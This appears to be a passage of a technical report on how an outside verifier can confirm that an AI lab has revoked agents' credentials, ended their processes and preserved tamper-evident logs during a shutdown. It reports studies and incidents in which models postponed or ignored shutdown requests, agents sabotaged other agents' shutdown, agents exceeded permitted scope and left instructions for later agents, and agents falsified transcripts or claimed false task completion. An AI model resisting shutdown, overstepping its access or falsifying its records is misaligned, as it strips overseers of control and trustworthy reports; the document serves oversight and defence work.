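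These results are mostly simple multiplication and did not involve a real service. They still show why a verifier should record how many requests succeeded after the order as well as how long access lasted. The limit of 50 applies to each credential separately, so 1,000 agents could still make 50,000 calls in total.

### The replay test

A verifier can measure revocation without seeing any code if it runs some of the services that check credentials. Suppose it sets up 30 small services that only accept or refuse requests and record the time. The laboratory's normal system issues test credentials for them, as it does for working agents. These credentials include access tokens, renewal tokens, certificates and credentials that one test agent has delegated to another. The verifier keeps copies and, from 11:50, presents each one every second from its own machines, so the result does not depend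 on whether the laboratory's network is up. It also opens some sessions and leaves them running.

All these requests should succeed before noon, which serves as the positive control. At noon the verifier gives the order and keeps sending requests. It tries to exchange the renewal tokens for new access tokens and to take another action in each open session. The revocation time for each credential is the time from the order to the last request that succeeded, and the longest of these is the revocation time for the whole system.

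A service can refuse a replayed credential for reasons other than revocation. The token may have expired, so the verifier should use tokens issued shortly before the order. The service may be down, so the verifier should also present a few credentials that the order does not cover and confirm that they still work. The disconnection may have cut off the issuer, in which case a service designed to reject credentials it cannot check will refuse them all. That refusal could end as soon as the connection returns, so the verifier should repeat the replay after the laboratory has reconnected the issuer. Some tokens work only with a secret key on the agent's machine, so the verifier has to replay them from that machine, or they would fail even without a revocation.

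The verifier's settings also affect the result. If its services check with the issuer on every request, they will refuse a revoked token almost immediately, even if the laboratory's real suppliers still accept it. Some of the 30 services should therefore check only signatures, some should store the issuer's answers for five minutes, and some should wait for announcements, roughly in the proportions found among the real services. A dishonest laboratory might still notify the verifier's services first, so the verifier can ask a few outside companies to accept test credentials at their own services.

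This work is necessary because the issuer's confirmation is not good evidence of revocation. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the issuer returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or the token was already invalid. A laboratory could therefore collect success codes by submitting invalid tokens, without revoking any that work.

An honest issuer can also be wrong about whether a revocation took effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment close to the replay test. It used eight gateways, programs that admit or refuse an agent's requests to use a tool, and two receivers, each of which passed revocation notices on to four of the gateways. The researchers revoked a session in Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, and replayed 225 calls. When both receivers passed the notice on, the gateways refused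 every call. When the researchers blocked one receiver from passing it on, 112 of the 225 calls succeeded, and each created a real file or database record. The blocked receiver had still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the two cases looked the same from Keycloak's side.

The result was identical in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Just under half the calls succeeded because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so that share does not indicate how often such faults occur in practice. The experiment does show that an issuer's records can be correct while access continues, so a verifier has to check the services. Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent that could react to events. After a working revocation, it made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When the notice was blocked, 344 calls succeeded and 145 of them changed something. The agent completed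 only 4 of its 60 tasks, so a more capable one might have done more with the same access.

### Keys that the laboratory cannot list or cancel

The test credentials represent the working ones only to the extent that the same system issued them. The verifier can extend the test by drawing a random sample from the laboratory's inventory of real credentials, using the same arithmetic as for servers. But the sample can't include a key that is missing from the inventory. An engineer may have pasted a key into a script years ago, or an agent may have opened an account with an outside service on its own. An agent that has broken into another company may also hold credentials it found there, which the laboratory never issued.

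Such omissions are likely even at a careful company. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion article in Help Net Security by a contributor from the compliance software company Sprinto, describes an agent that shares a token with two other automated programs. When the agent is retired, nobody can tell which permissions the other two still need. The article also warns that an agent can disappear from the inventory months before its credentials disappear from the lists of permissions. It gives no data on how common these problems are.

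The laboratory may know about a key from an outside company and still be unable to revoke it alone. If it deletes its own copy, its agents will lose access, but any other copy works until the issuing company cancels the key. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises revoking keys on the provider's own platform. He also recommends a separate key for each agent, so that the company can tell which agent is responsible if charges on a key start to climb. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology services company, warns that if a company has configured Google Cloud to trust tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity system, that setting remains after the agent is gone.

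Suppose the 1,000 agents use fixed keys from 60 companies. The laboratory can cancel the keys from 55 of them online in seconds, but the other five require an email to a support desk that opens at nine the next morning. The revocation time for the declared system is then 21 hours or more, however good the laboratory's own software is. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that an incident-response tool could send to another company's server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The proposal is still a draft, and Liu and colleagues note that its completion notice covers only the issuer's side.

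The verifier can get some independent evidence by asking the outside companies to list the live keys they have issued to the laboratory, then comparing those lists with the inventory. This would find keys missing from the inventory, but only those issued by companies the verifier thought to ask. It would also reveal who the laboratory's suppliers are, so the laboratory may prefer the companies to report only mismatches. The Help Net Security article suggests recording when each retired agent's identity was disabled and when anything last acted under it. If the second time is later than the first, the revocation failed. An outside company can usually supply the second time from its own records, which the laboratory does not control.

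Some companies will not answer. For such cases, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sensibly proposes recording the result as indeterminate and never treating silence or a timeout as success. The paper also stresses that revoking one token does not by itself revoke credentials derived from it or cancel work that a service has already accepted. The proposed method gave the expected result in all 17 test cases, but the tests involved no real outside services.

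A laboratory can reduce the problem in advance by keeping keys away from its agents. According to IT Brew, Greene has used a broker, a program that grants an agent access on demand without showing it the key. The agent cannot pass the key on, and the laboratory can cut off many agents in one place. Cutting them off leaves the key valid at the outside company, so the laboratory should still have that company cancel it.

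### Withdrawing legal authority

At common law, even after revoking an agent's authority, a principal who has presented the agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and does not know of the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) applies this rule to AI agents and argues that ordinary notice cannot keep up with an agent that deals with many parties at machine speed. The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each agent to an identified legal person and use a program called a legal interlock to check the agent's actions against contracts written partly in code.

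A breach of contract or an instruction from the responsible person can trigger revocation in AULA. The system that administers the agent sends the revocation to the agent's interlock, which acknowledges it and blocks all further actions that the contracts govern. Every credential derived from the agent's own becomes invalid, so the agents below it lose their authority without separate orders. The notice then goes to the interlocks of the other companies the agent deals with, which reject the credential. Afterwards, a public registry records the revocation. The system also records when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent itself stopped, so a verifier could calculate the interval between the two.

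AULA would not make revocation instant. A company that misses the notice can rely on the credential until it expires, so the validity period sets the longest possible delay, as with the 60-minute token. An agent created outside the framework has no derived credential to cancel. Companies inside the framework would refuse to deal with it, but it could still deal with others. Contracts may also provide for a notice period, or time to remedy a breach, before a revocation takes effect. Such terms are reasonable in a commercial dispute, but they could delay a laboratory's own shutdown if it had agreed to them without an exception for emergencies.

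None of this has yet passed a published test. Blycha and colleagues leave the exact rules for revocation in their protocol to future standards work. They describe AULA's ability to prevent particular failures as a design claim that still needs a formal specification and a threat model. The threat model would have to cover an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records, the case that would most worry a verifier. Simulations comparing the harm done by agents with and without AULA are under way at a supercomputing centre, and the results are to appear in a separate paper.

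## Showing that its processes have ended and stay ended

A system with no network connection and no working credentials can do little to the outside world, but it may still be running. A training run, for example, can go on improving a model without internet access. To rule this out, the laboratory has to end the processes and make sure that nothing restarts them.

A large job consists of many interdependent processes on different machines. In the example laboratory, a training run might occupy 4,000 servers while 400 copies of a finished model serve customers. A job has terminated when all its processes have ended and nothing under the laboratory's control will restart them unless an authorised person decides to. A verifier can check whether any processes are running at a given moment, but needs different evidence to establish that they will stay ended.

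### Why ended processes come back

Engineers usually give an orchestrator a target, such as 400 running copies, and it repeatedly compares that number with the copies it detects. If someone ends all 400 processes but leaves the target unchanged, the orchestrator detects none and starts 400 new ones. To prevent this, the engineers have to set the target to zero. That change may itself be reversed, because some companies keep such settings in a master file and run another program that restores them from the file every few minutes.

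Training runs can restart in a similar way. Their processes constantly exchange results, so when one of the 4,000 servers fails, the others usually cannot continue. The controlling software may then end the remaining processes and restart the whole run from its latest checkpoint. An engineer who ends the processes by hand can set off the same recovery.

Agents also leave work behind. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs independently. Its saved instructions and changes to settings can affect other programs after its run ends. In Lu's most awkward case, stopping the agent triggers new activity, because another program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers have good reasons to build such triggers, such as starting a backup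 when the main service fails. The laboratory therefore has to disable the trigger before it stops the agent, and if the service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

Lu proposes a "coordinated shutdown" for the environments in which laboratories test agents. The environment records every task that an agent starts or delegates, along with the permissions it uses. When someone orders a stop, a controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents cannot alter the record or the controller. A separate verifier then checks for anything that is still running or could restart. Lu reports no trial of this design.

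The design depends on the record being complete. Lu warns that if the record has gaps, operators cannot tell exactly which work belongs to the agent and may have to interrupt unrelated tasks. Gaps matter less in a full shutdown, because everything in the declared system has to stop anyway. A full shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a selective one, although it disrupts the laboratory far more.

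### Asking, forcing and cutting the power

An operator can ask a model to stop by putting a message into its input, but the agent stops only if the model's next output complies with the request. The operator can instead force a stop through the operating system, the software that runs all the other programs on a machine. The operating system can end a process without waiting for a response from the program or the model. A forced stop can still hang, for example when a program is waiting for a faulty disk, and then somebody has to switch off the power.

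Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how models respond to requests to shut down. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each recording off at some point, inserted a shutdown request carrying the operator's digital signature, and recorded what the model under test did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the signature. They counted any reply that postponed, refused or carried on with the task as non-compliance.

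The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that require typed commands; and SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Each of seven models was tested on 50 tasks or sessions from each collection, with six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

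The researchers also ran a smaller set of trials without the signature check, and another in which they hid a shutdown request in data the agent was reading. An agent should ignore a hidden request because it does not come from the operator.

| Model | Did not stop, SWE-bench | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench | Did not stop, SWE-chat | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
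|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature check clearly helped most models, but it did not always lead them to comply. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the model had asked for the check and been told that the request was genuine. Some models delayed the shutdown to finish their work. Kimi K3, for instance, postponed one confirmed shutdown to submit a finished repair. On the other two collections, most non-compliant replies contained only the next command for the task, so an operator who searched the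 logs for refusals would miss them.

These rates are low for a single agent but not for a fleet. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in 0.3 per cent of the Terminal-Bench trials. If 1,000 agents independently failed at that rate, about three would keep running, and the chance that all of them stopped would be 5 per cent. But agents may not behave independently. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that agents that would each accept being switched off can fail to accept it as a group. Financial Express reports that in controlled experiments with 17 models, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of multi-agent runs, against 8.4 per cent of control runs. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) concludes that shutdown becomes a doubtful safeguard when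 a company delegates it to agents.

None of this measures a laboratory's ability to end a process. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed on the two benchmarks, and they state that a reply agreeing to stop does not establish a lasting shutdown. A laboratory whose agents all stop when asked may still be unable to force a stop on the 40 servers that it left off its list, and one that can end every process within seconds may have a model that would ignore every request. The verifier therefore has to test forced stops separately from compliance with requests, and a claim of shutdown capability depends on the forced stops. The laboratory can demonstrate them on test programs written to ignore all requests to finish.

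Requests are still ordinarily useful. The purchasing agent could use half a minute's notice to cancel its order with the supplier, which a forced stop would leave in place. The laboratory can therefore ask the agent to stop, wait a fixed time and then force the stop whatever the agent replies. If the laboratory suspects that a model is resisting shutdown, it should skip the request, which would only warn the model.

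Cutting the power is the least selective method, and it does not by itself prevent processes from restarting. Checkpoints and schedules stay on the disks, and operators can set servers to start automatically when the power returns. The verifier should therefore watch what happens after the laboratory restores power, while the order to stay shut down is still in force.

### The stop of 28 July 2026

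The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to stop its own agents last summer. It was comparing seven models in 122 runs of simulated hacking exercises. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

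That hour includes the review and the decision, so the stop itself took less than an hour. This is a good result, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before the alert. The general security monitoring that caught it was not designed to watch the tests as they ran. AISI later found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

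The case also shows that an agent's work can outlast its run. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. Ending the first agent's process would not have prevented this, because the messages were on another company's servers. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

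A laboratory could not offer a stop like AISI's as a demonstration. AISI did the timing itself, although it intends to have METR conduct an independent review, and finding 122 runs in one research environment is much easier than finding every process on 20,000 servers. A verifier would need to make its own observations at the example laboratory.

### What a verifier can observe from outside

An agent's own report that it has stopped is poor evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes several cases in which agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted them. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, recommends relying on records from the systems that carry out actions and register their effects, and protecting those records from changes by the AI.

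The numbered messages that test disconnection can also test termination if the laboratory leaves the network open. At noon the verifier orders the laboratory to end the processes of the 1,000 test agents, and their messages should stop. A few test agents that the order does not cover keep sending, which confirms that the network is still open. Each agent also picks a random number when it starts and includes it in every message. If messages resume with the same random number, the process had only paused, and if they resume with a new one, something restarted the agent.

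The models that serve customers need a different check. Customers reach them at endpoints, which are network addresses that accept questions and return answers. The verifier can query every declared endpoint at unpredictable times, using new questions so that the laboratory can't reply with stored answers. Every endpoint should answer before the noon shutdown, and none should answer after it. This is a good way to find copies that are still running, because the software that distributes requests normally sends them to whichever copies remain, so even one working copy out of 400 is likely to answer.

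An unanswered query is weaker evidence than an answered one, because the laboratory could close an endpoint and leave the models behind it running. Queries will also fail if the laboratory has cut the network, so the verifier should send them before the cut or from inside the site. Queries cannot show whether a training run has stopped, because a training run has no endpoint.

To find out whether queued work has gone too, the verifier can plant harmless actions. Each test agent could arrange for five messages to reach the verifier's server:

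- one at 11:55;
- one at 12:30;
- one at two the next morning;
- one from a second agent, to which it has delegated the task;
- one from a program that sends it on losing contact with the test agent.

The 11:55 message should arrive, and the other four should not. If the last message arrives, the laboratory ended the agent before disabling the trigger. In a rehearsal without a shutdown order, the laboratory would end only the agent that sets off the last message. This would show that all five messages arrive when nobody cancels them.

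An order already sent to another company needs a separate test, because ending processes does not cancel it. The verifier could play a supplier that is holding an order to release at one o'clock. The laboratory passes if it finds the order in its records and asks the supplier to cancel it before then.

The verifier has to keep watching until the longest timer in the system has run out. For example, an orchestrator might wait up to five minutes before it retries a failed job, while another program restores its settings every 15 minutes. One maintenance job might run at two each morning, and another every Sunday. If the shutdown order comes at noon on a Monday, a verifier who watches for ten minutes would miss the restored settings, one who watches for an hour would miss the nightly job, and one who watches for a full day would miss the Sunday job.

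Few laboratories would interrupt service to customers for a week to run this test. They could keep only part of the system shut down for that long, or shorten the timers for the test. They could also set the clocks forward on some isolated machines, although this would make credentials expire and could stop a job for the wrong reason. None of these methods reliably covers a task that an agent has scheduled months ahead, so someone also has to inspect the lists of pending tasks.

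### Cameras and power meters

All these tests rely on programs or endpoints that the laboratory has declared. Physical evidence depends less on what the laboratory says it is running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how states could check on each other's AI work. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet. Their simplest proposal is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the AI chips and install security cameras to check that the declared chips stay there.

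In a shutdown, the same cameras could show that nobody moved servers out before the count or reconnected a row during the watch. Heat-sensitive cameras could show which machines were still blowing out warm air. Neither type of camera reveals what a machine is computing. Ordinary cameras would disclose the make of the machines and the layout of the building, so the laboratory may want the verifier to view the pictures on site and take none away.

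Power use is harder to conceal than software, because a working server has to draw electricity from somewhere. But a single meter for the whole fleet may be too coarse to show that every server has stopped. If its error can be as much as 0.5 per cent of its full 200-megawatt range, it could be out by 1 megawatt, which is the draw of 100 busy servers at 10 kilowatts each. The 40 forgotten servers would draw only 400 kilowatts, so the meter could not rule them out. Other meters have an error of 0.5 per cent of the actual reading, which is only 2 kilowatts on a load of 400, so the verifier needs to know which kind it has.

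The example also leaves out the power that idle servers draw for their fans, memory and waiting processors. This varies by server model, so the verifier should measure it on a few machines. If an idle server draws 2 kilowatts, 20,000 of them draw 40 megawatts, and a busy server draws only 8 kilowatts more than an idle one. The same error of 1 megawatt could then hide 125 busy servers. Any error in the estimate of idle draw adds to this. If the estimate is wrong by just 100 watts per server, the expected total is wrong by 2 megawatts, which is the extra draw of 250 busy servers.

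Switching the servers off removes most of this uncertainty, but the small controllers that connect them to the management network stay on. At 20 watts each, 20,000 controllers would draw 400 kilowatts, as much as the 40 forgotten servers. Opening the circuit breakers would bring the power reading to zero but also disable the management network, so the laboratory would have to copy any logs from the servers first.

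Metering each row is a better solution. A row of 20 servers draws 200 kilowatts when busy, or 10 per server, so an error of 0.5 per cent is only 1 kilowatt and one busy server among 19 idle ones shows clearly. The laboratory would need 1,000 such meters. Metering only a sample of rows would save money, but the forgotten servers are all in two rows, and meters on 100 random rows would have only a 19 per cent chance of covering at least one of those rows. The meters also have to sit between the servers and any backup batteries or generators, because a meter on the line from the grid can read zero while the servers run on backup power.

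Power readings are much better evidence of whether machines are working than of what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to classify a chip's activity from its power use when a state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to code and could learn what different workloads look like in the power readings, but a laboratory would resist giving that access. Another possible source of evidence is remote attestation, a statement signed by a chip about which software it has loaded.

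The difficulty matters most when an order stops training but lets the laboratory keep serving customers. The servers stay busy, so power meters cannot show whether the work is permitted. For a ban on large training runs, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The verifier would need physical access to the equipment but not access to any code. It would have to review the limits regularly, because researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, and a small model might be trained within a single group.

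## Showing that its logs are preserved

Power meters can show that machines have stopped working, but not what the agents did beforehand. For that the laboratory needs its logs. A preserved log has three properties:

- integrity, meaning that nobody has altered an entry;
- completeness, meaning that no entry is missing;
- availability, meaning that the log survives and the right people can read it.

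A log can easily have two of these properties without the third. If an engineer changes the log entry for an order of 900 pumps to 90, every event still has an entry, but that one is false. If the purchasing agent started a second agent through a program that keeps no records, every entry may be accurate while the most important one is missing. An accurate and complete log is useless if the only key that decrypts it was on a server the laboratory has since erased.

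### Which records matter

Investigators need several kinds of record to reconstruct what happened before and during a shutdown, including logs of tool calls (a model's requests to run code or use a service).

| Record | What it can settle | Who else may hold a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions, with the model's reasoning | What the agent was trying to do and whether it had delegated work | Usually nobody |
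| Tool calls | Which outside actions someone has to cancel or repair | The service that received the call |
| Network flows | Which machines exchanged data, and when they stopped | The network provider, or the verifier's own meter |
| Credential use | Which accounts the agent got into | The issuer and the relying services |
| Operators' commands | When staff ordered each step and what they did next | The verifier, for the orders it gave |

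The practices that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two partner agencies published in October 2026 cover much of this list. According to the National Law Review, the agencies ask operators to keep network logs and records of the actions and tool calls that the controls rejected. Rejected calls show what an agent attempted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leaves out the tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. This omission matters for a shutdown because credential use is one of the few things that another company also records. NIST may still fill the gap, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency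 is considering new material on AI telemetry and forensic evidence to accompany its general guidance on managing logs.

Investigators can't reliably replace a missing record by running the agent again. An AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to an account of a NIST workshop in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

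The entries also need exact times. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave outside investigators transcripts that showed roughly when each agent's run began and ended, but not when it took each action. The investigators had to reconstruct the missing times and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Approximate times were good enough for the history of an attack that lasted days, but a verifier needs more precise ones to tell whether an agent acted 40 seconds after a stop order.

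### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns any data, from a single word to a full set of weights, into a 32-byte hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different sets of data with the same hash, or to calculate the data from the hash.

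An outsider can still guess an entry from its hash. If an entry can only be "agent 412 allowed" or "agent 412 refused", the outsider can hash both and see which result matches. The laboratory should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it reveals the entry.

A hash chain ties the entries together in order. The laboratory hashes entry 1, then hashes entry 2 together with the result, then entry 3 together with that result, and so on. If eₙ is entry number n and H is the hashing method, then

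h₁ = H(e₁) and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ).

If someone alters entry 2, h₂ and every later hash change. A verifier who already holds the original last hash can detect the alteration by recomputing the chain from the log.

The drawback is that the verifier needs every entry after the one it is checking. For entry 500,000 in a log of 1,000,000, that means another 500,000 entries. The laboratory could design the chain so that the hashes of those entries were enough, but they would still come to 16 megabytes for that one check.

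A Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, needs far less. For a log of eight entries, the laboratory builds it as follows:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again, which gives two.
4. It hashes those two together, which gives one, the top hash.

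Suppose the verifier holds the top hash and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The laboratory shows it entry 3 and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, then with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. If the result matches the top hash, the verifier knows that entry 3 was in the log when the laboratory built the tree, without having seen any other entry.

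Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries that the tree can hold. Twenty hashes are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so a log of 1,000,000 entries needs 20. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for any one entry is 640 bytes, and the other 999,999 entries stay hidden. With a similarly small number of hashes, the laboratory can prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered and in the same order.

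### Publishing the top hash

A hash tree does not protect the log if the laboratory keeps the top hash to itself, because the laboratory can alter an entry and rebuild a tree of a million entries in seconds. The log is protected only once the laboratory gives the top hash to an outside party, which records when it arrived. The hash is then a commitment, meaning that it binds the laboratory to data it can reveal later and prove to be unchanged.

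Suppose the example laboratory sends the verifier a new top hash every ten minutes. At 12:07, during the shutdown, a manager finds two embarrassing entries, one from 11:52 and one from 12:04. If he alters the earlier one, the log will no longer match the hash that the verifier received at noon. He can alter the later one without being detected, because the laboratory has not yet sent a hash that covers it, and the hash it sends at 12:10 will look normal.

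Entries therefore stay exposed to tampering from when they are written until the next publication, and staff have most to hide in the first minutes of a shutdown. The laboratory can easily shorten the interval, since publishing a hash every second for a year produces only about one gigabyte of data. Collecting the entries is harder, because 20,000 servers at three sites have to deliver theirs before the laboratory can include them. An entry that takes 30 seconds to arrive is exposed for at least that long, however often the laboratory publishes.

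The network cut can also interrupt publication. The laboratory should publish a hash just before the cut and another after it has collected the last log entries. If every data connection is down by then, an engineer can read the hash over the telephone, since 32 bytes are only 64 hexadecimal characters.

A dishonest laboratory might keep two versions of its log and send the top hash of one to a regulator and the top hash of the other to an auditor. The recipients can catch this by comparing hashes, or the laboratory can post every hash publicly.

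### Events that never reach the log

Hashes protect an entry only once it is in the log. The tree is still valid if nobody recorded an event or if an entry was false from the beginning.

Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from the July incident and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of them, in what appeared to be small tests. They could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI stated in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements conflict unless the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, or OpenAI's review missed the cases. A hash published at the time could not settle the matter, because a falsified entry gets a valid hash like any other.

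The laboratory can reduce the danger by recording events outside the agent's reach. Under the October practices, operators should ensure that agents cannot access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs. In the example laboratory, a program that the agents can't change could copy each outgoing tool call to a separate log server, which would accept new entries but prevent changes to old ones. A one-way link could carry the entries, so that nothing on the agents' side could read the log or receive anything back from it. This protects the log well against agents but does little against the laboratory's own staff, who run the log server and decide what goes to it.

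To check for omissions, the verifier can plant events, which are harmless actions that the log should record. It might have the test agents carry out 300 of them before and during the shutdown. Some would be ordinary requests to the verifier's server or logins with test credentials, and others would be attempts to reach a forbidden address, which a laboratory has more reason to leave out. Each event contains a random code that the verifier keeps to itself until it has received a top hash covering the whole period. It then gives the laboratory the codes, and the laboratory has to produce the 300 entries with their proofs. The laboratory can't add a missing entry then without changing the top hash, and it doesn't have to show any other entries.

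If the logging system loses 1 per cent of events at random, the chance that at least one of the 300 is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent. If it loses 0.2 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent. These figures assume accidental losses, but a cheating laboratory that knows which agents belong to the test can log everything they do and leave out what other agents do.

Records at relying services help here because they cover the working agents too. A supplier can pick 50 requests it received before noon and ask the laboratory for the matching log entries, which may show that some are missing. The verifier can also pick entries from the log and ask the supplier whether it received those requests, which may expose fabricated entries. Requests should be matched by number where possible, since the two companies' clocks may differ by a few seconds.

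A comparison of this kind connected OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had been able to identify the agents from its own records alone.

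Wijk and colleagues also checked how complete the transcripts were by looking in them for 100 random messages from the unauthorised message board that the agents had shared. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The board was also not a fully independent record, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

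None of these checks helps with an event that involves only the agent and an unlogged machine, such as work that stays on the 40 forgotten servers.

### Stopping first or saving first

Ending a process erases its memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions, the keys to files it encrypted, programs it never saved to disk and log entries not yet sent. But saving the memory takes time, during which a running agent can do more harm.

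The laboratory often doesn't have to choose between stopping an agent and keeping its memory, because the operating system can freeze a process, which does both. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents uses 8 gigabytes. If each server saves its agent's memory to its own disk at 1 gigabyte a second, saving them all takes 8 seconds. Sending all 8 terabytes to another site at 10 gigabits a second would take about an hour and three quarters, so the laboratory should save locally and move the copies later. It doesn't have to save the weights from each server's memory, because it already has them on disk.

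A frozen agent hasn't terminated, since anyone with the right access can resume it, so the verifier should record the time of the freeze and the time of the ending separately. Freezing can also set off the kind of trigger that starts a new task when an agent's regular signal stops. The example laboratory could avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. publish the current top hash;
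2. revoke the credentials and disable schedules and triggers;
3. cut every path except the management network and the line to the log server;
4. freeze the agents and save their memory;
5. end the processes;
6. move the saved memory and remaining logs to protected storage, publish a final top hash and close the last paths.

If an agent is doing serious damage, the laboratory should end its process at once and accept the loss of data. Continuous logging reduces that loss. If the laboratory sends log entries off the server every second, a forced stop destroys about one second of entries, plus anything that was never logged.

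The verifier can test whether the laboratory saves its agents' memory by giving some test agents random numbers that they hold only in memory. After the shutdown, the laboratory has to recover the numbers from its saved copies.

The October practices address the same conflict without fully resolving it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices recommend that operators preserve model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments to the extent needed to investigate. An environment here means the machines, files and software in which an agent worked. Nobody can know in advance what an investigation will need, so a cautious laboratory has to save more than it expects to use. The practices also recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible and rebuilding compromised environments. Discarding machines after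 each run is safer, but it destroys the environment that investigators want. A laboratory that automates its shutdowns, as the practices advise, therefore also has to automate the copying and make sure it happens first.

OpenAI preserved only some of the evidence from its own incident. On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, it took a compromised server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which was close to the right sequence. The next day it switched to a fresh copy of the software, which by its own account erased the messages that agents had left there. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date. Most of the later transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' environments had been reset while they worked, so routine resets lost evidence even without a shutdown.

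Preserved weights are a working copy of the model that the laboratory has just shut down, so the declared system should include them. OpenAI moved the weights of the research model behind most of the attack into restricted storage, removed the other copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This was sensible, but it meant that the outside investigators could not query the model to run experiments and had to work from transcripts. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either.

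### Who can read the log, and for how long

A lab has to keep a log until somebody knows that they need it. TechRadar reports three recent delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. In each case, a service that deletes its records after 60 days would have had none left to compare. The verifier can check from time to time that the log still exists by asking for randomly chosen entries with their proofs.

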